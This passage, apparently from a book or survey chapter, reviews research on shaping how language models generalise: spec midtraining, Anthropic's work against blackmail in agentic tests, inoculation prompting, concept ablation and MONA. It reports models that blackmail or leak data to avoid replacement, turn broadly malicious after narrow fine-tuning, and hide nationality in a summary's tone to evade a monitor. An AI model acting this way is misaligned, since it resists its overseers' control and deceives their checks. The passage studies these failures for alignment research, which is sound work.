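In Li and colleagues' simplest experiment, the developer wants a model that prefers affordable, accessible things, but has only conversations in which the assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. These preferences fit a concern for affordability, a fondness for American culture, or just a taste in cheese. Li and colleagues wrote two specs that explained the same preferences, one by affordability and the other by pro-America values. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small base model from Meta, each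 on documents about one of the specs, and then fine-tuned both on the same cheese conversations.

To measure generalisation, Li and colleagues asked the models about topics the cheese data did not cover. The affordability model consistently preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, and the pro-America model endorsed more pro-America positions on economic and cultural questions. The result held on average over four random seeds. Models trained on the spec documents and general conversations, but not the cheese data, showed the intended values less strongly. Conversations about cheese had apparently strengthened a model's views on cars or politics, in a direction that depended on the documents it had already seen.

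Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment on six models and looked more closely at this last point. Documents praising affordability might make a model favour cheap things whatever happens afterwards. To find out whether the cheese data and the documents do more together than separately, they calculated

interaction = (score with documents and cheese − score with cheese only) − (score with documents only − score with neither)

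Suppose a model picks the affordable option at a rate of 0.50 with neither kind of data, 0.55 with cheese only and 0.70 with documents only. If the two effects add up, the rate with both will be 0.75 and the interaction will be zero. A rate of 0.90 would give an interaction of 0.15.

Of the twelve interactions (six models, two values each), six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The Llama model had an interaction of 0.16 for the pro-America spec and none for affordability, while a Mistral model had 0.20 for affordability and none for America. In three of the six models, the pro-America documents produced stronger pro-America answers without the cheese data than with it. Baines and colleagues ran each case only once and had to reconstruct some of the data and scoring, so their replication is approximate. It still suggests that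 a stated reason can determine how a model extends ambiguous demonstrations, but not dependably at this scale.

### From conversations to an email agent

Li and colleagues also tried a less artificial problem. In tests of agentic misalignment, a model works as a company's email agent and reads in the messages that the company may replace it. It can then try to prevent this, for instance by leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. The spec for this experiment explained how fear of termination can distort judgement, and why a system with limited knowledge should distrust the thought that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning data contained only short conversations, with no email or other tools.

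The table gives the share of tests in which two models from the company Alibaba took a harmful action.

| | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| After fine-tuning on demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| After spec documents and the same fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |
| The same model as in the row above, measured again by Baines and colleagues | 3% | 11% |

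The spec documents had a very large effect on Qwen2.5. For Qwen3, most of the improvement came from the demonstrations, and on the second measurement the documents lowered the rate only from 14% to 11%. With the documents, the models needed 10 to 60 times fewer demonstrations to reach the same rate. But when Li and colleagues increased the number of demonstrations to 80,000, Qwen3's rate fell close to zero without the documents, provided that the demonstrations included reasoning. The test was then too easy to show whether the documents still helped.

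In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues compared explaining rules with adding more of them. They wrote three specs with the same five core rules. The first only stated the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third divided them into many subrules until it was as long as the second. Matching the lengths helped separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of a longer document. Both longer specs reduced harmful behaviour compared with the bare rules.

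The advantage of explanations was clearer for one fault. Models trained on the bare rules sometimes reinterpreted a safety rule to justify a harmful action, as someone might cite a duty to protect the company while sabotaging a colleague. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3, the rates were 6%, 2% and zero. Marr's account of the cash register suggests that reasons might help because someone who knows a rule's purpose can recognise a reading that defeats it.

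### Deliberation in the demonstrations

Anthropic had the same problem with its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace most of this behaviour to a gap in safety training, which had consisted largely of ordinary chat and included no tool-use tasks.

Their first remedy was to train on thousands of "honeypots", scenarios that resembled the test. Each gave the assistant a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. The assistant declined the unethical option in every example, but training on these examples barely helped. They then generated new answers with an extra instruction telling the model to think carefully about its role and its ethical obligations, and removed that instruction before training on the answers. The assistant still declined in these answers,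 but put more effort into explaining why.

In a third data set, called "difficult advice", the user rather than the assistant faces the dilemma and asks for help. One user, for example, runs security for a power grid and wonders whether to let automated defences act without human approval. The assistant discusses the problem but takes no action itself.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Average misalignment rate |
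|---|---|---|
| No added data | 0 | 22% |
| Honeypots in which the assistant declines | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots in which it also deliberates about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |

The misalignment rate is an average over three tests, covering blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The advice data matched the largest honeypot set on this rate with about a twenty-eighth of the tokens, although it looked much less like the tests. It also produced the best overall result on a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on honeypot data, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data.

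Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. The comparison between the two smaller honeypot sets supports this, since the assistant declined in both. But the comparison is imperfect because the most successful instruction also told the model to be transparent, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans, so its answers may have differed in conduct as well as in explanation. Another result has the same problem. When the researchers skipped the last step in making the advice data, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the misalignment rate was 19% instead of about 1%. The rewriting clearly mattered, but it could have improved the advice as well as the reasons for it. Variety also helped without added reasons. Reinforcement learning on harmful requests reduced misalignment faster when the researchers added varied instructions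 and descriptions of tools that the model never needed.

The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution, mixed with fictional stories about admirable AI systems. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. To test whether such gains last, they put four versions of a smaller Claude model through reinforcement learning. Three of the versions had already trained on the constitution documents. The benefit of the documents lasted, as did the benefit of good chat data. But the reinforcement learning used tasks aimed at harmlessness, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating.

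### When a trait becomes a habit

Google DeepMind combined the two approaches in its Gemini 3 Flash model. Its researchers wrote a short list of desirable traits and generated documents about a Gemini with those traits. They then fine-tuned the model on conversations that displayed the traits and tested it on four kinds of situation unlike the training data. In one, the model acted as therapist to a client with escalating delusions, and in another, an adversary pressed it for five turns to violate a particular trait.

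The conversations improved behaviour on all four tests, though only mildly on some, and the documents improved it on most. The documents were better at teaching the model to name the traits when asked about its values. But this knowledge came before the behaviour, and early versions could list the traits more accurately without reliably showing them in conversation. The team also spent weeks getting no benefit from documents, often because the training damaged the model's other abilities.

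One failure resembles the shortcuts that networks learn from photographs. To teach the model when to act on its own initiative, the team wrote examples in which it asked for clarification of a vague request. Each example was sensible, but the model learned to do this all the time, even when a user asked what 1 + 1 is. The rule "if the request is vague, ask" fitted the data, but since nearly every request in the data was vague, "always ask" fitted almost as well and was simpler.

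The most successful traits document explained when not to follow a trait and how to weigh one against another. The team suspects that these explanations helped, but did not test them separately. Such guidance addresses conflicts that reasons alone may not resolve, because two principles can each have a good reason and still require opposite things.

In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for such conflicts. They took 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations and generated more than 300,000 requests that set one value against another. In one, an internet company asks whether it should charge poorer communities less, which sets social equity against business effectiveness. Claude Opus 4's answer favoured the lower price, while the answer from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 emphasised profitability.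 Zhang and colleagues scored the answers of twelve models from 0, for strongly opposing a value, to 6, for strongly favouring it. At least two models differed meaningfully on more than 220,000 requests, and on more than 70,000 some models favoured a value that others opposed.

They then compared five OpenAI models with OpenAI's own Model Spec. All five violated it 5 to 13 times as often on requests where models disagreed strongly. Many of these cases involved contradictions between the spec's principles. If someone asks for information that could be dangerous but also has legitimate research uses, answering may break a safety restriction, while refusing breaks the principle of assuming best intentions. No output for that request satisfies the whole spec, so training has to favour one principle over the other, and the spec does not determine which.

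Other cases depended on interpretation. When three language models judged whether answers complied with the Model Spec, their agreement was only 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A spec's text can therefore leave unclear what it requires, even before training begins. Zhang and colleagues caution that models also differ because of their pretraining data and other parts of their training, and that relying on Claude's values, and on Claude models as the main judges, may have biased the results.

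### What later training can override

The spec can also conflict with the demonstrations. Baines and colleagues studied this in an invented world where an AI clerk assigns trading voyages to crews. One set of documents described clerks who follow a charter, which assigns voyages by qualifications and by how little work each crew has had, without mentioning price. Another set described clerks who choose the cheapest crew. The researchers trained two copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 110 billion weights, each on 190 million tokens from a different set. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same 8,192 decisions, in which the right crew under the charter was always also the cheapest.

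When the charter and the price later favoured different crews, the charter model chose the charter's crew 90% of the time, and the price model chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. This is a cleaner version of the cheese result. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with decisions that favoured the other policy, the charter model chose the charter's crew only 13% of the time, and the price model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time.

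Baines and colleagues describe the effect of midtraining as brittle, but the result can also be read as the model learning from its data. Of the examples the charter model saw, 8,028 fit both policies and 164 fit only choosing by price, so choosing by price was the only one of the two policies that fit every example. On this reading, the documents act as an inductive bias that determines which strategy the model learns when the demonstrations fit both, but loses its influence when some demonstrations fit only one. This is still a serious limitation, because few developers can be sure that less than 2% of their demonstrations contradict the spec.

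The email-agent tests gave a milder version of the same result. With spec documents, Qwen2.5's rate of harmful behaviour rose from 6% to 31% when 2% of its demonstrations contradicted the spec. Without the documents, the rate was 65%. At 20% contradictory data, the model with the documents was about as harmful as it had been before this training.

Reinforcement learning weakened the documents' influence even without contradictory examples. In one of Google's Gemma models, the charter documents increased charter-following by 34% over a control model when followed by supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8% when followed by reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous task. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* also reported discouraging results in March 2026. The researchers trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini, a small reasoning model, on 230,000 documents about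 AI systems that behave well, and another copy on documents about systems that behave badly. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, the copies still differed on questions close to the documents, but showed no consistent difference on more realistic tests.

These results are compatible with the persistence that Kutasov and colleagues found. Their reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, whereas OpenAI deliberately left out safety training. OpenAI's documents also told stories about fictional AI systems rather than explaining a spec.

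### Whether the model acts for the stated reason

If two models receive the same demonstrations but different explanations, and then behave differently on new inputs, the explanations must have changed what training produced. This alone doesn't show that either model acts for the reason it was given. A model that does should at least rely on the regularity stated in that reason. If it prefers cream cheese because cream cheese is affordable, the preference should reverse when cream cheese costs sixty dollars a tub and Brie costs two. A model that has merely learned to link cream cheese with cheap cars would also choose the cheap car, but might still choose cream cheese at those prices. Like Davies's test of revision, changing the prices tests how a system responds when one fact changes. Both models could correctly answer Li and colleagues' questions about art and fashion, which measure how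 far a preference spreads.

There is evidence that links between topics can spread behaviour to distant topics. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, used documents to tie unsafe behaviour to an invented word. This partly confined the behaviour to prompts containing that word, though similar prompts without it could still bring the behaviour back. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) studied models that become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code. In all twelve settings, the effect was weaker for prompts whose internal activity in the original network was less similar to that of the fine-tuning data. If good behaviour spreads in the same way, preferences about cheese could spread to cars because documents had brought the two topics closer together, without any judgement about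 cost.

In OpenAI's experiment, a model given documents about badly behaved AI systems scored at least as well on every chat test as a model given no such documents, and on one test it scored higher than a model given documents about well-behaved systems. OpenAI suggests that simply making the subject of alignment more prominent may have helped. This effect cannot explain the cheese experiment, where the two sets of documents had different effects, but it could explain part of the gain whenever researchers compare ethical documents with none.

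Another possibility is a change of persona, the character that a language model takes on when it answers. Some of Anthropic's results fit this explanation well. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a sabotage test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Stories about kind and ethical AI characters reduced blackmail even though the stories were not about blackmail. After training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had not fully adopted the Claude persona.

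Kutasov and colleagues partly intended this, hoping that detailed descriptions of Claude's character would let fine-tuning on a few traits bring out all the others. If the character is good, a developer may not mind that the model never worked through the argument for each trait. But the two explanations predict different behaviour. A model that relies on the reason against blackmail should refuse to blackmail whatever name it is given, whereas one that relies on a persona can be expected to refuse only while it stays in that persona.

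Asking a model for its reason does not establish which reason it acts on. In the voyage experiment, the 164 contrary examples turned the charter model toward the cheapest crew, but it explained and endorsed the charter about as often as before. After reinforcement learning, a model that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted phrases from the charter documents and then chose by price. *Self-CTRL* (2026) also starts from the observation that language models often fail to follow the principles they state.

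Baines and colleagues ran a test close to changing the price of the cheese, making the charter's choice steadily more expensive relative to the cheapest crew. After ambiguous fine-tuning, the charter model kept choosing the charter's crew, as a model that relied on the charter should. After fine-tuning with the 2% of contrary examples, its choices shifted toward the cheaper crew as the price gap grew. The documents seem to have determined which regularity the model used, at least when the fine-tuning was ambiguous.

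The documents did less to make the model follow the charter as a whole. They described the clerks' basic objective as applying the charter exactly. In a further experiment, Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on decisions that demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. A model that followed those five because they belonged to the charter should also have followed the other two. The documents raised GLM's compliance with the missing clauses from 19% to 53%, and that of a smaller Gemma model from 26% to 37%. The gain shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of the two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions.

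In a similar experiment with an invented programming language, fine-tuning on four rules even made the models less likely to use four others they had learned from documents. GLM's use of those other rules fell from 75% to 50%.

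## Specifying the regularities by changing the training context or blocking features

Model spec midtraining puts reasons into separate documents. A developer can also work on the demonstrations directly without changing the assistant's answers, either by rewriting the request before each answer or by stopping the network from using a particular feature during training.

### Insecure code for a class

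Betley and colleagues (2025) found that training on insecure code can make a model broadly harmful, an effect they named emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security hole that the user didn't ask for and the assistant doesn't mention. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment* that the model then gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time, for instance praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. The rate rose to 65% when the questions imitated the format of a coding task.

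In one control, Betley and colleagues kept the assistant's insecure code but changed the user's messages to request insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. The wording and purpose varied across examples. A second control paired the original requests with secure code. Neither control produced broad misalignment.

The teaching version technically has a different target, because its inputs are different. Insecure code is the right response when a user asks for it for teaching, but not when a user asks for ordinary coding help. However, neither data set contains the questions Betley and colleagues used to measure misalignment, such as how to make a quick buck, so neither specifies how to answer them. The difference in answers to those questions must come from what the models learned from the code and its context.

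Betley and colleagues suggested that a teaching purpose explains why an assistant would write insecure code without malice. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, describe the same idea in causal terms. In their account, the way the developers collected the data tied a coding task to a malicious persona, so the model could not learn one without the other. Since the control reused the same code, the persona cannot come from the code alone and must depend on how the code fits the request.

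Dubiński and colleagues later repeated the teaching condition with seven copies of GPT-4.1. On ordinary questions, misalignment was close to zero, as before. When they wrapped each question in a note about preparing materials for a class, misalignment averaged 7.1%, while copies trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without the note. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, at 0.3%. For GPT-4.1, the teaching purpose had partly confined the misalignment to classroom contexts instead of preventing it. The narrow habit also survived, since Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found in *Inoculation Prompting* that models trained on the teaching data wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the original data.

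### Asking for the unwanted trait

Tan and colleagues see the teaching request as a case of a more general method, inoculation prompting. The method applies when the available answers show both a trait the developer wants and an unwanted one.

1. Put a short instruction before each training example that asks for the unwanted trait.
2. Leave the answers as they are, and fine-tune on them in the usual way.
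3. Remove the instruction when the model goes into use.

Tan and colleagues took English maths problems and gave them correct answers in capitalised Spanish. Fine-tuning on this data normally teaches a model both to answer in Spanish and to write in capitals. They trained one copy of the small model Qwen2.5-7B with the instruction "You always respond in Spanish" before every example. On new questions, with only a neutral request to be concise, this copy answered in capitalised English 75% of the time and never in lower-case Spanish. A second copy, trained with an instruction to write in capitals, answered in lower-case Spanish 96% of the time. Neither combination appeared in the training answers. The result was somewhat fragile, because the first copy's rate of capitalised English fell to 35% when the neutral prompt did not ask it to be concise.

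They also tried the method on three data sets that cause emergent misalignment, including the insecure code. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced misalignment in all three, and the models still wrote insecure code when nothing in the prompt asked for it. One of the data sets contained only odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Few people would call these malicious, but training on them made GPT-4.1 somewhat misaligned, and an instruction to be evil counteracted this. So a developer cannot always tell from reading the data which trait to name in the instruction.

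### Why a request might prevent learning

Tan and colleagues think that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. Suppose that before fine-tuning, a model gives Spanish and capitals a probability of 0.01 each and treats them as independent. Each contributes −log 0.01, about 4.6, to the loss. If the instruction raises the probability of Spanish to 0.9, the language contributes only about 0.1, while the capitals still contribute 4.6. The model can then remove almost all the remaining loss only by learning to capitalise. In a simple choice between languages, training raises the model's score for Spanish in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability of Spanish, and the instruction reduces 1 − p from 0.99 to 0.1.

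*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) gives a formal version for training that rewards some answers more than others. If the answers stay the same and only the instruction is new,

remaining reward = original reward − β × log(probability of the answer with the instruction ÷ probability without it)

Here β is a constant that converts log-probabilities into units of reward. If the instruction has already made an answer much more likely, less reward is left to train the trait.

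Several results support this account. Tan and colleagues compared an instruction saying that the model's code often contains a subtle error with a closely matched one that mentioned code but no errors. Only the first reduced misalignment. In another experiment, they taught a model to speak German after the instruction "You are Alice" and Spanish after "You are Bob", then fine-tuned it on German answers. When an ordinary instruction came before those answers, the model started speaking German after "You are Bob" too, but when "You are Alice" came before them, it kept speaking Spanish after "You are Bob". "You are Alice" had no such effect when Tan and colleagues skipped the first stage, because the model had not learned to associate Alice with German.

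*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens inside a model during such training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on "evil" answers, such as advice on manipulating people. Inoculation prompts lowered the average loss on these answers from 3.70 to 3.36 per token, making each token about 1.4 times as probable on average. Neutral prompts raised the loss to 3.83. This fits the idea that the inoculation prompt explains part of the data.

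Grant and colleagues also measured whether the gradient pushed the model's internal activity toward evil. They represented evil as a direction, a list of numbers computed by subtracting the model's average activity on the opposite kind of answers from its average activity on evil answers. The cosine between the push and this direction, which is positive when training strengthens the trait, was 0.0122 without a defence and 0.0023 with inoculation. When they deleted the push along this direction and used no inoculation, the model became just as evil (89.6 on a scale of 100, against 90.0 without the deletion). When they deleted it during inoculated training, the protection remained (1.1, against 1.2). The smaller push along this direction therefore cannot be the whole explanation for the protection, or even a necessary part of it.

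The lower loss may not be needed either. A related method, preventative steering, adds the evil direction to the model's activations during training and removes it afterwards. At the strength Grant and colleagues mainly used, it raised the loss but still protected the model. It also reduced a trait that a model had already acquired, which inoculation did only slightly.

Grant and colleagues also tested whether any unusual prompt would work, as it might if the model tied whatever it learned to the words in front of it. An arbitrary prompt was not enough, at least in this set-up. Random sentences left 97% of the trait in place, and neutral instructions left 95%. Prompts that asked for flattery instead of evil left 66% on average, but single prompts varied enormously. The model did tie some of what it learned to the training context, since most of the evil that remained after proper inoculation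 disappeared when the system prompt (the instruction that precedes a conversation) differed from the one in training.

### Traits that come back and traits that go missing

A model that has learned to be malicious only when a prompt asks for it has still learned to be malicious. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against the insecure-code data with the "malicious, evil" instruction, then tested it under other system prompts. Some harmless prompts, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", brought the misalignment back. The same prompts did not cause misalignment in the original model or in one trained on secure code.

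One training set mixed 90 answers that matched facts about Adolf Hitler's life with about 3,000 ordinary ones. Without inoculation, the fine-tuned model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time in the format of the 90 answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten copies with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". This suppressed the persona in nine of them when there was no system prompt, but restoring the instruction made those nine call themselves Hitler nearly every time. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back in many runs, though it means the opposite. With a different inoculation prompt, the persona returned only for very similar wording, so the choice of prompt can matter a great deal and is hard to get right in advance.

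*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Prompts that bring a trait back tend to put the model in an internal state similar to its state during inoculated training, and this similarity predicts the trait's return better than similarity of wording does. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models.

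One remedy is to use an instruction that no user can type. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) replace the English sentence with a new token and delete the token before release. This suppressed several harmful behaviours, including cheating on tasks, but failed for flattery and harassment. Their analysis suggests that the model can still produce the suppressed behaviour, but only on inputs that users cannot enter. Similar inputs may still trigger it. O'Brien and colleagues found that, for a model trained with an invented token, the word "quarantine" in the system prompt raised the misalignment score from 0.21 to 0.51.

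These experiments mostly use answers written by another model or by a differently prompted one. Anthropic reports that inoculation cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in its own reinforcement learning, where the model learns from answers it has just produced under the same prompt. Dubiński and colleagues moved closer to this setup by training GPT-4.1 on its own answers. In a test with deliberately false trivia answers, the inoculation prompt then brought out misalignment in 11.6% of responses, against 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced the misalignment, but neither change eliminated it.

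Inoculation can also suppress the trait a developer wants. Grant and colleagues trained a model on evil answers written in capitals and measured how strongly it learned each trait. Capitals were the wanted trait. When they drew each example's instruction at random from three, the evil score fell from 91.9 to 31.5, but the share of capitals also fell, from 99.4% to 54.8%. A single fixed instruction almost eliminated both. A likely reason is that every example of the wanted trait also followed the instruction, so the model could treat both traits as consequences of it.

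Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, address this by finding a few training examples that show only the wanted trait. They put varied prompts that do not request the unwanted trait before these clean examples, repeat the examples until they fill a quarter of the training, and inoculate the rest. When clean examples made up only 5% of the original data, the model kept more of the wanted trait and leaked less of the unwanted one than under ordinary inoculation, on average across six combinations of model and traits. Mislabelling clean examples as unclean did little harm, but including unclean examples in the clean set substantially increased the leakage.

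Prompting cannot elicit a trait that the model is unable or unwilling to show. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on French answers in a cipher it could not yet write. They wanted it to learn French without the cipher, and asking for the cipher did not help. So they first trained an adapter, a small removable set of extra weights, on examples of the unwanted trait alone. They attached it with its weights fixed during the main training and removed it afterwards. With the adapter already supplying the cipher, the model learned to speak some French without reliably learning the cipher. The plain version of the method also left no new triggers in three tests for them, although it kept less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompts did.

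### Blocking a feature

Developers can also forbid a feature outright. In 2017 Ross and colleagues asked people to mark the parts of an input that should not matter, and added a penalty to the loss:

loss = prediction loss + λ × (sum of squared gradients of the prediction for the marked parts)

The gradients measure how strongly the prediction responds to small changes in each marked part, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. In the photographs of skin lesions, someone could mark the surgical ink, and training would then favour networks that respond to other parts of the picture.

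Malice is harder to mark because it isn't tied to particular words, so researchers look for it in a model's internal activity. Penalties on that activity have worked poorly. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an attempt to penalise changes along a trait's direction, after which the model learned to represent the trait along other directions. In another attempt, a second pass through the data was enough to get around the penalty.

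Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes the direction altogether. If h is the list of numbers that represents the model's activity at some point and v is the unwanted direction, scaled to length 1, then

h′ = h − (h · v)v

For example, if h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), h′ is (0, 4). A later weight that multiplies the first number now multiplies zero, so changing that weight cannot lower the loss and its gradient is zero. As Riché and colleagues describe, the method also removes the direction from the gradients that flow back to earlier layers, so training does not push those layers to write anything along it. The model has to fit the same answers using the remaining directions. After training, the developer stops subtracting the component along v.

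To find v, Casademunt and colleagues compared the original model with one that had already gone wrong in fine-tuning, and a person or a language model then judged which differences represented the unwanted concept. In a later comparison over nine set-ups, Riché and colleagues found that concept ablation did worse on average than their adapters at keeping the wanted trait while suppressing the unwanted one, although the uncertainty was wide. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), also a later test, reports that concept ablation only modestly reduced the traces of the training topic that remain in a model's activity after narrow fine-tuning.

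Gilligan-Lee and colleagues raise two objections to concept ablation. First, somebody must identify the unwanted concept beforehand, and nobody had expected emergent misalignment before Betley and colleagues found it. Second, the original model may use the same direction for legitimate purposes, in which case removing it makes the task harder to learn. For example, a model needs some representation of malicious behaviour to recognise an attack on a program.

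Their own method starts with an ordinary fine-tuning run. They extract the strongest single pattern from the resulting weight changes at each place in the network, discard the run, and train again from the beginning. This time they subtract from every gradient g its component along the pattern P, scaled to length 1:

g′ = g − (g · P)P

The model keeps whatever it originally had along P, but training adds nothing there. On the insecure-code data, this removed all measured misalignment in a model with 32 billion weights and preserved 98% of what the model had learned about the task. In a much smaller model, it reduced misalignment from bad medical advice about fivefold.

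The method needs no label for the unwanted concept, but it assumes that the concept appears in all the examples and changes the weights more than the task does. A malicious persona that appears across varied programs might meet this assumption. If the task produces the strongest pattern, the method would block the task, so Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest that developers inspect the pattern and decide whether to remove it. This requires some of the knowledge that the method was meant to do without.

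### What the developer has to know in advance

| Method | What the developer must supply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate purpose in each request | An innocent explanation of the answers | Misalignment can return in similar contexts |
| Inoculation prompt | A description that makes the model show the trait | Related wording can bring the trait back, and wanted traits may weaken |
| Inoculation with clean examples | The same description, and some answers without the trait | Errors in choosing the clean examples cause leakage |
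| Inoculation adapter | Separate examples of the unwanted trait | The model learns less of the wanted trait |
| Penalty on input features | Marks on the irrelevant parts of each input | Many traits have no fixed place in the input |
| Concept ablation | An internal direction for the unwanted concept | It may remove useful information or miss other directions |
| Gradient projection by Gilligan-Lee and colleagues | A judgement that the strongest pattern is unwanted | It blocks the task if the assumption is wrong |

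In a small problem, excluding one regularity can be enough to determine the function. In the earlier example with four bits, the developer wanted a yes whenever the first bit was 1, but 64 functions fitted the ten labels, including one that also depended on the second bit. If the developer prevents the system from using the second bit, each label covers two inputs instead of one, and only one to four functions remain, depending on which inputs have labels.

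In larger problems, blocking one feature can leave most cases unspecified. With 20 bits and 10,000 labels, blocking one bit leaves at least 514,288 of the 524,288 combinations of the other 19 bits without a label. The developer would need to name more unwanted regularities or rely on the system's inductive bias to choose the right one among those that remain.

Dymkiewicz and colleagues saw a practical version of this when they tried to teach a model to speak French without capitals. Most of the training answers were in capitalised French and followed an instruction asking for capitals. The model learned to speak ordinary French when the remaining, clean examples were in ordinary French. When those examples contained neither French nor capitals, it avoided capitals but spoke hardly more French than before fine-tuning.

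## Specifying the process through written reasoning steps

A developer who knows how a task should be done can specify the steps instead of blocking unwanted features. This seems easy with language models, because many write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Kutasov and colleagues used such text to convey values, but a developer can also reward the steps themselves.

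"Process-based training" can mean process supervision, in which a person or a program scores the steps a model writes. It can also mean training based on an overseer's judgment of how good each action looks in advance, regardless of how the action turns out.

The score for a written reasoning step can still depend on outcomes. For example, a program can score a step by completing the solution many times from that point and counting how often the final answer is right. Feedback can also be independent of outcomes without covering written reasoning, as when an overseer approves a proposed email without seeing the reasoning that led to it.

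### Judging actions in foresight

In 2022 Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argued for process-based systems in a post for Ought, an organisation that was building an AI research assistant. They wanted systems whose parts people can understand, with direct supervision of the reasoning steps, but some of their examples are about judging decisions before the results are known. In one, an AI system advises a company on product launches and hiring. Outcome-based training would favour the decisions that later raised profits, while process-based training would have the system imitate decisions that look good in advance to a human supervisor who has evaluated them thoroughly.

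One reason to prefer foresight is that outcomes often arrive too late to train on, as with a forecast about events thirty years away. Another is that any measure of outcomes only approximates what people want, so a capable system might find it easier to tamper with the measure than to do the job. Stuhlmüller and Byun note that people already trust some results because of how they were produced. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its deployment followed a well-understood plan. But they also concede that training a whole system on a single metric can almost always improve that metric, and that such systems had replaced more structured ones in vision and language.

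Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the idea of foresight into a training rule, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a step credit for everything that follows from it:

credit for a step = reward for that step + expected rewards for all later steps

MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be:

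credit for a step = reward for that step + overseer's approval of that step

The rule is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward through a series of steps that its developers would not want and might not notice. In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model reviewed invented loan applications. It first wrote a summary of each application that was supposed to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time.

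With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, although its summaries almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. In one example, it summarised a Welsh applicant favourably but warned that an English applicant with identical finances needed careful consideration. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, leaving the correct answer the same, the model's score fell sharply. A model trained with MONA scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality made little difference to its score.

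Both models received the same rewards for each step, but ordinary training also credited a summary with the reward for the decision that followed. A revealing tone could therefore add the reward from up to thirty more correct decisions in every hundred under ordinary training, but it added no reward under MONA.

The approval must not depend on real results. In another version of the experiment, a frozen model made a decision from each summary, and the summary was approved if the decision was right. The model being trained again learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries, even though it was still optimising only one step at a time.

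### What foresight leaves open

MONA influences how a series of actions fits together, but it does not specify or limit the computation behind each one. A model could work on a proposal for five hours in a way nobody can follow, and the method would still apply as long as the overseer judged the proposal without seeing its results.

A model trained this way might also acquire long-term goals. It can better predict what an overseer will approve if it can predict what the overseer expects to happen later. A model that cares about later events could therefore earn the same rewards in training as one that cares only about approval, much as reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level earned the same rewards in CoinRun. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA removes an incentive for multi-step hacks but does not guarantee that a model will avoid them.

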